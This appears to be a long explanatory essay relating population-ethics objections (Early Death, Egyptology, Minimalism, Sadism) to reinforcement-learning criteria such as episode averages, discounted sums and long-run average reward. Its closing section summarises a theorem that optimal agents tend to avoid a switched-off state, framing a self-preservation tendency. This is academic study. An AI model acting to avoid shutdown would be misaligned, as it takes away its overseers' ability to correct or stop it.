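Grill lists four objections that philosophers typically raise against the average view: Early Death, Egyptology, Minimalism and Sadism. The Early Death objection is that, on the average view, the outcome is better if a person dies at once when their welfare from now on would be below the population average. This implication seems especially implausible when the average is high.

The closest match to the episode average is an example in Hurka's *Average Utilitarianisms* (1982). Hurka imagines a person who has enjoyed 1,000 units of happiness a year so far and would enjoy 900 a year from now on, on a scale where the best that anyone manages today is 10. A theory that values the average happiness per moment within a life implies that the person must not live the extra years. If the person is 50, ten more years would add 9,000 units of happiness but lower the average from 1,000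 to about 983. For the same reason, the averaging agent turns down a reward of 3 after a reward of 5.

More often, the objection compares a person with other people. Greaves (2017), in *Climate change and optimum population*, applies it to the "total average" view, which sums the average welfare of the people alive at each moment:

$$V = \sum_t \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{i \in P_t} w_i(t),$$

where $P_t$ is the set of people alive at time $t$ and $w_i(t)$ is person $i$'s welfare at that time. Suppose people have constant welfare levels of 100, 101 and so on up to 110, and even 100 is an extremely good life. The view implies that it would be better if everyone below 110 died as soon as possible. With equal numbers at each level, the average at every later moment would rise from 105 to 110. The people who die lose a great deal and nobody gains, so the view conflicts with the principle that a change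 which is worse for some people and better for nobody is not an improvement.

Greaves traces the problem to the weight given to each moment of a person's life. If ten people are alive in Joe's youth and twenty in his middle age, a unit of his welfare counts for 1/10 when he is young and 1/20 when he is middle-aged. Extra misery in his youth can then make the outcome worse even if extra satisfaction in middle age fully makes up for it over his whole life.

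### Averaging whole lives

Grill replies by averaging people's lifetime welfare, so an early death reduces the welfare of one life but does not remove that life from the count. Suppose one person has a lifetime welfare of 800, and another has accumulated 200 by the age of 40 and would gain another 200 by living on. The second person's death would lower the average from $(800+400)/2 = 600$ to $(800+200)/2 = 500$, even though their lifetime welfare is below average either way. Death raises the average only if the person's remaining years would be bad on the whole, and Grill thinks that most people would accept this.

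Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, also rank only complete histories of the world, using lifetime welfare. They do so because the average view, applied to a single period, recommends painlessly killing people whose welfare is below average as long as this affects nobody else. Over a complete history, killing someone shortens a life but doesn't change the number of people who ever live.

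This is a good defence of the average view as philosophers usually state it, but it does not support averaging reward within an episode. A life's welfare over time corresponds to an episode's summed reward, so an agent that applied Grill's criterion to a single life would maximize the sum. The expected summed reward used in ordinary reinforcement learning also has the structure Grill recommends, since it adds up the rewards within each possible episode and then averages over episodes.

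Hurka raises a difficulty for anyone who sums over times but averages over people. It parallels Sidgwick's question of how an egoist could give equal weight to pleasures at different times in one life but no weight to other people's pleasures, when the two cases look formally alike. A defender needs a relevant difference between times and people to justify treating them differently, and Hurka finds it hard to see what that could be.

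Averaging over both answers this complaint but has worse results elsewhere. The table gives Hurka's verdicts on four versions of the average view.

| Version | Can favour ending a happy life early | Can favour letting a happy humanity die out | Can favour a barely positive existence if it is long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum within each life, then average over lives | no | yes | yes |
| Average over people at each moment, then sum over moments | yes | no | yes |
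| Average within each life, then over lives | yes | yes | no |
| Average over people at each moment, then over moments | yes | yes | no |

The first row gives the version that Grill uses against Early Death. Hurka argues against it with a case in which lives so far have contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, but future lives will contain 90,000 because of a change in the climate. Any child born from now on would lower the average, so this version implies that people should stop having children. The averaging agent applies the same stopping rule to steps instead of lives.

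### Egyptology and the need for memory

The case of the warmer climate depends on how happy people were in the past, and the next objection is to that dependence. According to Tarsney and colleagues, the philosopher Jeff McMahan raised it in 1981, and Parfit gave the version about the ancient Egyptians in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If the Egyptians had a very high quality of life, a child born today is more likely to lower the average over all lives. But Parfit thinks research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

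In a numerical example from Blackorby and colleagues, a parent has a child with a disability and can spend resources either on helping that child or on having a second child. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead.

| | Parent | First child | Second child | Average if Euclid had 4 | Average if Euclid had −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the first child | 6 | 5 | – | **5** | 1/3 |
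| Have a second child | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | **1/2** |

On the average view, the parent should help the first child if Euclid had a good life and have another child if he had a bad one. On the total view, having another child is better in either case, because the family's total welfare is then 12 rather than 11. Many people find this conclusion wrong for other reasons, but the total view at least doesn't require the parent to find out how good Euclid's life was. Blackorby and colleagues express this idea as axioms about whose welfare may affect a ranking, which a later section discusses.

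The Egyptology objection to average welfare, that the value of adding a life depends on how well people lived in the past, has an exact counterpart in reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent's first step gives a reward of 2 or 4 with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. There the agent can stop or take one last step for a reward of 3. Continuing raises the average from 2 to 2.5 if the first reward was 2, but lowers it from 4 to 3.5 if the first reward was 4. To maximize the average, the agent should continue after a 2 and stop after a 4, but a policy that depends only on the current state can't do both.

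A policy that always stops has an expected average of 3, and so does one that always continues. Tossing a coin doesn't help either. An agent that remembers its first reward can do better:

$$\tfrac12 \times 2.5 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = 3.25.$$

The agent also needs to know how many steps it has taken. Suppose its average so far is 4 and it must choose between one more step with a reward of 12 and three more steps with a reward of 8 each. If it has taken one step so far, the first option gives the higher final average, 8 rather than 7. If it has taken nine, the second option does, with 5 rather than 4.8.

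An averaging agent can forget the order in which its rewards came, though. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies agents that weigh uncertain gains and losses in a way modelled on human choices. It proves that, in tasks of bounded length, for any policy that uses the full history, there is one that uses only the current state and the accumulated reward and produces the same probabilities of states and accumulated rewards at every step. An averaging agent therefore needs only the current state, the accumulated reward and a step counter.

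In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) show how to train such an agent with ordinary methods. They add the running total and the step count to the state, and replace each reward with the change it makes to the average. If the average before the first step counts as zero, the rewards 5, 3, 1, −1 become 5, −1, −1, −1. The new rewards add up to the average at every point, so an agent that maximizes their sum stops after the first step. The bad episode −10, −4, −4 becomes −10, 3, 1, and the same agent continues. Nägele and colleagues prove that every policy has the same expected score in the original and converted tasks, so the guarantees of standard algorithms still apply.

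Their method covers many other objectives that depend on past rewards. In a small test, the agent had to maximize the lower of two rewards, and the best second action depended on whether the first reward had been 1 or −1. Earlier methods failed because they left the first reward out of the state. Another experiment used the Sharpe ratio, which investors calculate by dividing the mean return by its standard deviation. Agents trained on the exact ratio reached 13.33 in the training years, against 10.51 for agents trained on the usual approximation. In the test years, they scored 0.51 and 0.53, which is no clear difference. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the agents had adapted too closely to the training years.

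An engineer can therefore deal with Egyptology by adding two numbers to the state. This makes learning harder, because the agent has more situations to distinguish, but it isn't absurd. Parfit objects that the past should have no bearing on the decision, and giving the agent a better memory doesn't address that objection.

Parfit adds that the distant future matters in the same objectionable way. If later generations will have extremely good lives, a child born now is more likely to lower the average. Similarly, the effect of an optional step on an agent's average reward depends on the rewards that come later in the episode. Suppose an agent has received a reward of 2 and can take a detour with a reward of 3 before a required final step. If the final reward is 8, the detour lowers the average from 5 to about 4.33. If the final reward is 1, the detour raises the average from 1.5 to 2. Under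 summed reward, the detour adds 3 in both cases.

### Minimalism

The averaging agent ends the running example after one step because no later reward is as high as the first. Grill uses the name Minimalism for the corresponding objection, that the average view can prefer a tiny happy population to a huge one.

Parfit imagines a history in which only Eve and Adam ever live. He finds it hard to believe, but not absurd, that it would be worse if a billion billion other people lived instead, all almost as well off. His reason is that it is in one way bad if nobody's life is quite as good as Eve's and Adam's would have been. But he thinks it is absurd to claim that it would be worse if the billion billion people lived in addition to Eve and Adam and took nothing from them. The agent's choice is like this second case, because taking the reward of 3 would not reduce the 5 it already has.

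Averaging can even favour an outcome that is worse for everyone who remains. In another of Parfit's cases, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists have only enough of the antidote for France. The French would have been the best-off nation, but they end up slightly worse off without the rest of the world. Suppose there would have been 100 million French people at welfare 100 and five billion others at 80, for an average of about 80.4. If only the French exist and their welfare drops to 99, the average is 99. Similarly, an agent maximising average reward within an episode would accept 99 instead of 100 on its best step if that let it avoid many steps worth 80.

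Grill is willing to accept Minimalism. He suggests that people drawn to the average view probably don't think extra people make the world better. He also suspects that we dislike tiny populations because we value culture and diversity, and he proposes testing this by imagining the addition of exact copies of existing lives, which would bring nothing new except welfare. For readers who remain unconvinced, he suggests giving separate value to having enough births in each period. A designer could do something similar by setting a minimum episode length. With a minimum of three steps, the averaging agent in the running example would stop after the third step, as the summing agent does.

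### Sadism

The case of the agent that prolonged its bad episode parallels the fourth objection, Sadism. Grill defines Sadism as the implication that it can be good to start lives that are not worth living. In Parfit's Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing because sadistic tyrants make them suffer. The tyrants truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less. On the average view, people ought to have these children, since that would raise the average.

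Adding a bad life can raise the average even if few existing lives are terrible. Blackorby and colleagues take two people with welfare 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises it to about −3.33. The average view in effect uses the current average as its critical level, so when that average is negative, adding some lives that are bad for the people who live them counts as an improvement.

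Parfit compares ten people who each suffer agony for fifty years with ten million people who each suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. The average view ranks the first case as worse, although the second contains nearly a million times as much suffering. Similarly, an agent that maximizes average reward per step would prefer ten million steps with a reward of −9.99 each to ten steps with a reward of −10 each.

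Even when the average is positive, averaging can rank adding a few bad lives above adding more good ones, as a positive critical level can. Many philosophers now use the name "sadistic conclusion" for this problem instead. In an example from Tarsney and colleagues, ten people have welfare 10. Adding one person at −1 brings the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 brings it to 8.5. After ten rewards of 10, an agent that maximises average reward would likewise choose one more step at −1 over two more at 1.

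We can compare averages without choosing a zero for reward, and these results are the drawback. If we add 12 to every reward in the bad episode −10, −4, −4, we get 2, 8, 8, and continuing now looks sensible. The averages rise from 2 to 5 to 6, by the same amounts as before. A rising average shows only that later steps are better than earlier ones, so we can't use it to distinguish a mediocre episode that becomes good from a terrible one that becomes less terrible.

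### The Sum of Averages View

Grill groups people by year of birth in order to avoid Egyptology. If $m_t$ people are born in year $t$ and person $i$ has lifetime welfare $w_i$, then

$$a_t = \frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{i=1}^{m_t} w_i, \qquad V = \sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t.$$

He calls this the Sum of Averages View. The Egyptians' welfare affects only the averages for their own years, so it cannot change whether a child born today makes things better.

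A life must count towards the year of birth, because the obvious alternatives bring back Early Death. Suppose we count each life in every year that it lasts. One person lives for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 90. Another can live for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 50, or die at 70 with 48. The value is 5,600 if the second person lives to 80 and 5,730 if they die at 70, because their below-average life is then left out of the last ten yearly averages. Counting each life in its year of death has a similar fault. Grill gives a case in which a person loses 10 units of welfare by dying a year earlier, but the value rises from 100 to 135.

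Using the year of birth makes it matter when people are born. In Grill's example, two people have welfare 90 and one has welfare 10.

| | Born in year 1 | Born in year 2 | Averages | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the better-off people born first | 90, 90 | 10 | 90 + 10 | 100 |
| One better-off person born later | 90 | 10, 90 | 90 + 50 | 140 |

Grill accepts this result because he thinks it better for every generation to do well than for some to do well and others badly. Years without births have a stranger effect. If 100 people, each with welfare 100, are born in year 1, nobody in year 2, and another 100 such people in year 3, the value is 200. Delaying one of the year 1 births until year 2 raises the value to 300. Grill would smooth this out with a moving average that includes births from the 15 years before and after each year.

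Because the view adds up averages, it gives value to humanity's survival, unlike the ordinary average view. Adding up averages also brings back a version of the repugnant conclusion that Hurka had pointed out. If 1,000 is the welfare of an extremely good life and 1 that of a life barely worth living, five million years at an average of 1,000 are worth as much as five billion years, roughly the time the sun has left, at an average of 1. Grill says readers may take him to accept this. As an alternative, he suggests giving extra weight to high averages, so that a mediocre future would have to be much longer to match a short excellent one. He rejects the idea that later generations should count for less.

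Tarsney and colleagues argue that the view does not escape Egyptology either. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider the welfare of Egyptians living at the same time across the Atlantic, whom she could never meet. If animals count, parents might do well to avoid conceiving a child in a year when vast numbers of cicadas hatch, because a happy child makes more difference to the average of a smaller group. Special relativity raises another problem, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first. They could therefore assign the same births to different periods and reach different totals.

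Grill limits the view to future lives with positive welfare. He thinks the welfare of people already alive, and of future people whose lives would be bad, should not depend on how others are doing. This avoids Sadism, but he then needs a further theory to value everyone else and combine the results.

As a similar compromise, an agent could divide an episode into blocks, average the rewards in each block and add up the averages. With blocks of two steps, stopping after the first, second, third or fourth step of the running example gives a score of 5, 4, 5 or 4, respectively. The agent is indifferent between stopping after the first step, as an averaging agent would, and after the third, as a summing agent would. The criterion is the sum if each block is one step long, and the average if one block covers the whole episode. Tarsney and colleagues make the same observation about dividing a population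 into groups.

### Two averages when the length is uncertain

When episode length is random, "average reward per step" can mean two things. Let $S$ be the summed reward and $N$ the number of steps. The expected ratio $\mathbb{E}[S/N]$ is the expected value of an episode's average reward. The ratio of expectations $\mathbb{E}[S]/\mathbb{E}[N]$ is the expected total reward divided by the expected number of steps.

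Suppose a policy always collects a total reward of 10, in either one step or nine with equal probability. The average reward per step is 10 in the short episode and about 1.11 in the long one, so the expected ratio is about 5.56. The expected total is 10 and the expected length is 5, so the ratio of expectations is 2. A second policy that always collects 10 in four steps scores 2.5 on both measures. The first policy therefore ranks higher by the expected ratio but lower by the ratio of expectations.

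The expected ratio gives each episode the same weight, so the one-step episode counts as much as the nine-step one, whereas the ratio of expectations gives each step the same weight. Average welfare is ambiguous in the same way. If one person lives for one year and another for nine, and each has a lifetime welfare of 10, their average welfare per year is 5.56 when we average within each life and then across lives, but 2 when we pool their ten years.

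The choice also determines whether the agent needs to remember its past. In the earlier example, the agent received 2 or 4 and could then take a last step worth 3. If that step is worth 3.5 instead, the scores are as follows.

| Policy | Expected ratio | Ratio of expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 3 | 3 |
| Always continue | 3.25 | **3.25** |
| Continue only after a 2 | **3.375** | 3.17 |

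With the expected ratio, the agent should stop if it has already received 4, because a further 3.5 would lower that episode's average. With the ratio of expectations, it should continue whatever it has already received, because 3.5 is more than 3.25, the best ratio it can achieve. That threshold is the same in every episode, so the agent's earlier reward doesn't affect the decision and the Egyptology objection doesn't apply.

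Developers of language models face the same choice when they divide by the length of a response. If an agent repeats the same task many times, its total reward divided by its total number of steps approaches the expected total reward per episode divided by the expected episode length.

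## Discounted sums

A discounted sum gives each step of an episode less weight than the one before it, whereas summing and averaging give every step the same weight. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes the discounted sum as the most popular criterion in the field. Economists use the same formula to value the welfare of future generations.

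### A finite value for an endless stream

Write $r_t$ for the reward $t$ steps ahead, so that $r_0$ is the next reward. The discounted sum is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts for 0.9 of its size, and the one after that for 0.81.

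Suppose the reward is 1 at every step forever. Multiplying the series by $\gamma$ gives the same series without its first term, so $\gamma G = G - 1$ and

$$G = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A reward of 2 forever is worth 20. Without discounting, both sums would be infinite, and an agent that compared them could not tell that the second stream is better. If every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, the discounted sum lies between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$.

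Most of the weight falls on the early steps. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* measures this by the effective horizon $\ln(1/2)/\ln\gamma$, the number of first steps that carry half the total weight. This horizon is about 7 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### What the discount factor can stand for

Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish tasks in which the discount factor describes something real from tasks in which a designer adds it for convenience. In the first kind, it may express a preference for earlier rewards, such as that of an investor who can earn interest on money received sooner. A discount factor of $\gamma$ matches an interest rate of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ per step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the rate is about 11%, since 0.9 invested at that rate grows to 1 after one step.

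The discount factor $\gamma$ may instead describe the risk that something outside the agent's control ends the process, such as somebody switching off a robot or its engine failing. If the chance of this is the same at every step, it equals $1-\gamma$.

Often neither description applies, and the discount factor is only a computational device that keeps sums finite and makes learning easier. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls finite sums an unsatisfactory justification because they don't explain what the factor means, and prefers to interpret it as a rough model of a limited lifetime. In its example, a controller samples a process once an hour, and the process has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or about 175,000 hours. This requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.999998. The factor of 0.99 that Kostrikov and colleagues used in their imitation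 example would give the same process an expected life of 100 hours.

### Discounting as a chance of ending

Suppose that after each step the process continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise ends, whatever the agent does. The agent receives the reward $t$ steps ahead only if the process has survived $t$ of these chances to end, which has probability $\gamma^t$. That reward therefore adds $\gamma^t r_t$ to the expected total. If $N$ is the number of steps before the end,

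$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\Bigr] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr(N > t)\, r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t.$$

The left side is an expected undiscounted sum, and the right side is the discounted sum. When the rewards are random, the same identity holds for their expected values. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) remarks that the discounted setting can describe a process that is certain to end, though people often mistake it for one with an infinite horizon.

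If every reward is 1, the discounted sum equals the expected number of steps, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the mean lifetime at this discount factor as 19 periods because it doesn't count the first period.

*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) extends the identity to episodes whose length follows any distribution that the agent can't influence, such as a user's visits to a website. The weight on a step is the probability that the episode lasts at least that long. If every episode has exactly 100 steps, the weights are 1 up to step 100 and 0 afterwards, which gives the ordinary sum. Weights of the form $\gamma^t$ require the episode to have a constant chance of ending at each step.

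An agent may also not know what that chance is. Suppose it is equally likely to be 2% or 20% per step. The weight on a reward $t$ steps ahead is then the average of $0.98^t$ and $0.8^t$. It falls by 11% over the first step but by only about 2% per step after 20 steps, because a process that has survived so long probably has the lower risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the version for a continuous range of possible risks. If the agent's beliefs about the risk follow a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the weight at time $t$ is

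$$\left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+t}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

This is hyperbolic discounting. Its discount factor falls much more slowly than $\gamma^t$ in the long run. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, it falls so slowly that a reward of 1 at every step again has infinite value.

### Extinction risk and impartiality between times

If $r_t$ is the total welfare of everyone alive in period $t$, the identity lets us interpret discounting in a way that fits the total view. Suppose the world has a constant chance $1-\gamma$ of ending after each period, we cannot change that chance, and the time after the end counts as zero. The discounted sum is then the expected total welfare, and welfare in the distant future counts for less only because it is less likely to exist.

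The expected number of periods is the same for every policy, so moving the zero of the welfare scale doesn't change the ranking, as in any endless task with discounting. Dividing the expected total by the expected number of periods multiplies every policy's value by $1-\gamma$, so this average ranks policies the same way as the total. The expected ratio of the total to the number of periods can rank them differently.

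The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, discounted future welfare at 0.1% a year to allow for extinction. That implies a nearly 1 in 10 chance of extinction over a century. Suppose we accept this figure but use a discount factor of 0.98 a year. People a century from now have a 90% chance of existing, but their welfare gets a weight of only 13%. Even if they were certain to exist, each unit of their welfare would count for about a seventh of a unit today. That part of the discount departs from impartiality between times.

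A fixed factor also gives the wrong answer if the agent can reduce the risk, as Dewanto and Gallagher warn in discussing termination that depends on actions. Suppose the world has welfare 1 per period and a 10% chance of ending after each, so its expected total is 10. If we could permanently cut the risk to 5% by giving up the first unit, the expected total would be $0.95 \times 20 = 19$. A planner who kept discounting at 0.9 would value this option at $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and reject it.

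Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asks how much of its income a nation should save. He refuses to discount later enjoyments, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and saying it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He assumes at this point that no disaster will destroy the nation's savings, so he is objecting to valuing earlier welfare more, not to allowing for risk. He also separates welfare from money. Someone who can lend at interest should value a pound next year below a pound today, but that doesn't make next year's happiness less valuable. In his illustration of a constant discount rate, welfare counts twice as much as welfare a century later and four times as much as welfare two centuries later, which requires a rate of only about 0.7% a year.

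Ramsey gives no further argument for impartiality, though economists have since derived it from axioms. He did discount the future in an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge society. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao reconciles the talk with the paper by suggesting that Ramsey was describing his own attitude to the future in the talk and asking what a society should do in the paper (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, 2023).

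In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) answer impartialists by appealing to agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to David Hume that allows people to give more weight to those closer to them. They think this probably matches public attitudes around the world. This is a serious reply, but it supports weighting people by their relationship to us more than it supports a weight that shrinks by the same proportion every year. It also doesn't obviously explain why people should care less about the later years of their own lives.

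Ramsey argues that if we discount, the rate must be constant. Suppose each generation discounts heavily over the next fifty years and lightly after that. People in 1928 would compare welfare in 2000 with welfare in 2050 at the low rate, but people in 2000 would use the high rate and abandon the plan made in 1928. The agent that was unsure about its risk of ending avoids this inconsistency if it learns from its own survival. After 20 steps it discounts the next step by about 2%, as it planned at the start. It would depart from its plan only if it forgot what it had learned and went back to discounting the next step by 11%.

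Discounting blocks the repugnant conclusion within one life. At a factor of 0.99 a year, Haydn's 77 years at welfare 100 are worth about 5,400, while an oyster that lives forever at 0.01 a year is worth 1. The oyster's life is worth more only when the factor exceeds about 0.9999987, which corresponds to an expected life of 770,000 years. However, discounting reduces the value of excellent late moments as heavily as that of dull ones. At $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, a reward of 100 at every step forever, starting 100 steps from now, is worth about 0.027, so an agent would give it up for a single reward of 1 now.

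### Hurrying and delay

An agent that maximizes a discounted sum should continue an episode exactly when some continuation has a positive discounted sum. In the running example, discounting does not change the stopping point.

| Stop after step | Reward at that step | Summed reward | Discounted, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Discounted, $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
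| 3 | 1 | **9** | **8.51** | **6.75** |
| 4 | −1 | 8 | 7.78 | 6.63 |

Discounting shrinks a reward but never changes its sign. The rewards in this stream are positive up to step 3 and negative afterwards, so the answer is the same for every discount factor above zero.

The discount factor $\gamma$ can determine whether an agent accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose an agent can either stop now or take a reward of −2 followed by +3 at the next step. Continuing is worth $-2 + 3\gamma$, which is positive only if $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3. If the gain comes ten steps after the loss, $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.96. A summing agent continues in both cases. Discounting can also make an agent accept a gain now that leads to a larger loss later. If a reward of 2 commits the agent to a loss of 3 at the next step, a summing agent refuses it, but a discounting agent with $\gamma$ below 2/3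 accepts.

Now suppose the only reward in an episode comes at its end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a final reward of 10 is worth 7.29 from three steps away and 3.49 from ten, so the agent hurries. A final penalty of 10 is worth −7.29 from three steps away and −3.49 from ten, so the agent delays, and it avoids the penalty altogether if it can go on forever. With summed reward, the finishing time makes no difference as long as the episode finishes.

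*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that discounting a final reward makes no difference when all episodes have the same length, since it multiplies every outcome by the same number. When success ends an episode early, the agent may accept a lower chance of success to finish sooner. Suppose a faster policy succeeds three steps from now with probability 0.8, and a slower one succeeds ten steps from now with probability 0.9. For a final reward of 1, their values at $\gamma = 0.9$ are 0.58 and 0.31, so the agent chooses the faster policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$ they are 0.78 and 0.81, so it chooses the slower one. If a designer cares only about the probability of success, the paper's remedy is to set $\gamma$ to 1, which is safe as long as every episode ends.

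The agent hurries because discounting is equivalent to ending the process at a random time. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) studies a process that tries to reach a target before it dies out. Discounting the reward for reaching the target is equivalent to adding a clock that stops the process at a random time, so the best policy maximizes the chance of reaching the target before either extinction or the clock ends the process. If the real problem has no such clock, the agent takes risks to beat a deadline that its designer introduced by discounting.

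Discounting can also make an agent accept endless losses. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and leaving gives −20. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever is worth −10, so the agent never leaves, although its undiscounted losses grow without limit. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result for deterministic tasks in which every step has the same reward $r$. The agent does best to finish as soon as possible if the value assigned to the end is above $r/(1-\gamma)$, and to put off the end if it is below.

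Their main example has two ordinary states. Moving from the first to the second gives a reward of $-1$. From the second, the agent can finish for a reward of $-1$ or return to the first for a reward of $\gamma$. Starting from the first state, finishing directly has a discounted value of $-1-\gamma$. Each round trip has a discounted value of $-1+\gamma^2$, measured from its start, and repeating it forever has a value of $-1$, so the discounting agent loops forever. Without discounting, each round trip loses $1-\gamma$, so looping forever gives a total reward of $-\infty$, compared with $-2$ for finishing directly.

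Yin and colleagues conclude that raising $\gamma$ may not help, however close to 1 it gets, but in their example the reward for going back rises with $\gamma$. If we fix that reward at 0.9, the agent finishes once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.966. Their remedy of assigning the end a value of $2/\gamma$ also works in the original example, because it raises the value of finishing to $-1+\gamma$, which is better than −1.

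### Why engineers discount

Q-learning and similar algorithms repeatedly replace an estimate of the reward ahead with the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for what follows. Suppose there is one state, with a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the true value is 10. Starting from an estimate of 0, the updates give 1, 1.9 and 2.71. Each update multiplies the error by 0.9, so it shrinks from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29. Such an update is called a contraction, and Dewanto and Gallagher explain that it guarantees a single correct answer that the estimates approach from any starting point. With $\gamma = 1$, the same updates give 1, 2, 3 and grow without limit.

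Discounting also makes estimates less noisy. If every reward varies randomly and independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the discounted sum has variance $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about $5\sigma^2$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $50\sigma^2$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent with a lower discount factor can therefore learn from fewer episodes, but its estimates are biased because they leave out much of the future.

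Discounted sums are also convenient because their theory holds for every finite task. Methods based on the long-run average reward require knowing or assuming whether a policy always ends up in the same set of recurring states, which an agent that is still exploring can't easily check.

### The cost of an arbitrary factor

These advantages weaken as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the one-state example, halving the error takes about 7 updates at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Yin and colleagues add that very high discount factors can make training unstable. A designer who picks the factor only for computational reasons therefore has an incentive to set it low, which changes the agent's objective.

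Dewanto and Gallagher tested this on a small navigation task that restarted whenever the agent finished. Agents with a discount factor of about 0.83 or more could learn the policy with the best long-run average reward, but higher factors slowed learning. Agents with lower factors settled on worse policies. The threshold changed with the task's size and rewards, so 0.83 is not a guide to other tasks. Calculating the threshold is hard even for someone who knows exactly how the task works.

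Trying a few discount factors and watching for a change may not reveal the threshold either. Suppose an agent can take a detour with rewards of −4, 13 and −10, and can't turn back. The detour's discounted sum is $-4 + 13\gamma - 10\gamma^2$, which is positive only when $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 0.8. Agents with factors of 0.3 and 0.9 refuse the detour, as a summing agent would because the rewards total −1, but an agent with a factor of 0.65 takes it. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 can therefore lower the total reward an agent gets before raising it again.

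A low discount factor is sometimes a sensible compromise. Dewanto and Gallagher cite an argument by Petrik and Scherrer that, when rewards are rare, lowering the factor can reduce estimation errors by more than it distorts the goal. But they ask whether it is ethical to run a suboptimal policy forever only because somebody chose the wrong criterion.

According to Dewanto and Gallagher, researchers usually train agents on a discounted sum of rewards but evaluate them by the undiscounted sum over test runs of a fixed length. When runs are equally long, ranking agents by this sum is the same as ranking them by average reward per step, which Dewanto and Gallagher argue would often be the better training objective.

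## Long-run average reward

An agent that maximizes its episode average can change the number of steps it divides by, because it can stop early. If operation never ends, the agent has no such control. Its long-run average reward, or gain, is

$$g = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t\Bigr].$$

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this criterion to Ronald Howard, who studied it in 1960. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the gain is finite for every policy that depends only on the current state.

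A stream that gives a reward of 100 at each of the first thousand steps and 1 at every later step has a gain of 1. Its average is still about 1.1 after a million steps, but the effect of the early rewards on the average shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. To apply the gain to an episode, we therefore have to decide what happens after the episode ends.

### If the end lasts forever

With the usual terminal state, every reward after the episode ends is zero. An agent that stops after the second step of the running example has collected 8, so its average after $n$ steps is $8/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The other three stopping points also have a gain of zero, and so would an episode that ended with a reward of −1,000. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the gain can't be used to choose between policies in such a task.

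If the agent can either continue forever or end, the gain distinguishes the two. A reward of 0.01 at every step forever has a higher gain than a million steps at 100 followed by the end, and a reward of −0.01 at every step forever has a lower gain than a single loss of 1,000 followed by the end. An immortal oyster with mild pleasures would therefore have a higher gain than Haydn, even if he had lived for a billion years.

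*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about how often the gain favours ending. The paper fixes the states and the possible moves between them, then considers every way of assigning the same rewards to the states. Suppose an agent can settle forever in any of three states: switched off, in room 1 or in room 2. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. The agent settles wherever the reward is 3, which is the "off" state in two cases and a room in the other four.

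In general, if the agent could settle in at least one other state, at least as many reward assignments favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. They treat "game over" as a terminal state and note that a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns of behaviour. For most reward assignments, a policy with the highest possible gain avoids dying immediately, even though few of these assignments resemble the game's real scoring.

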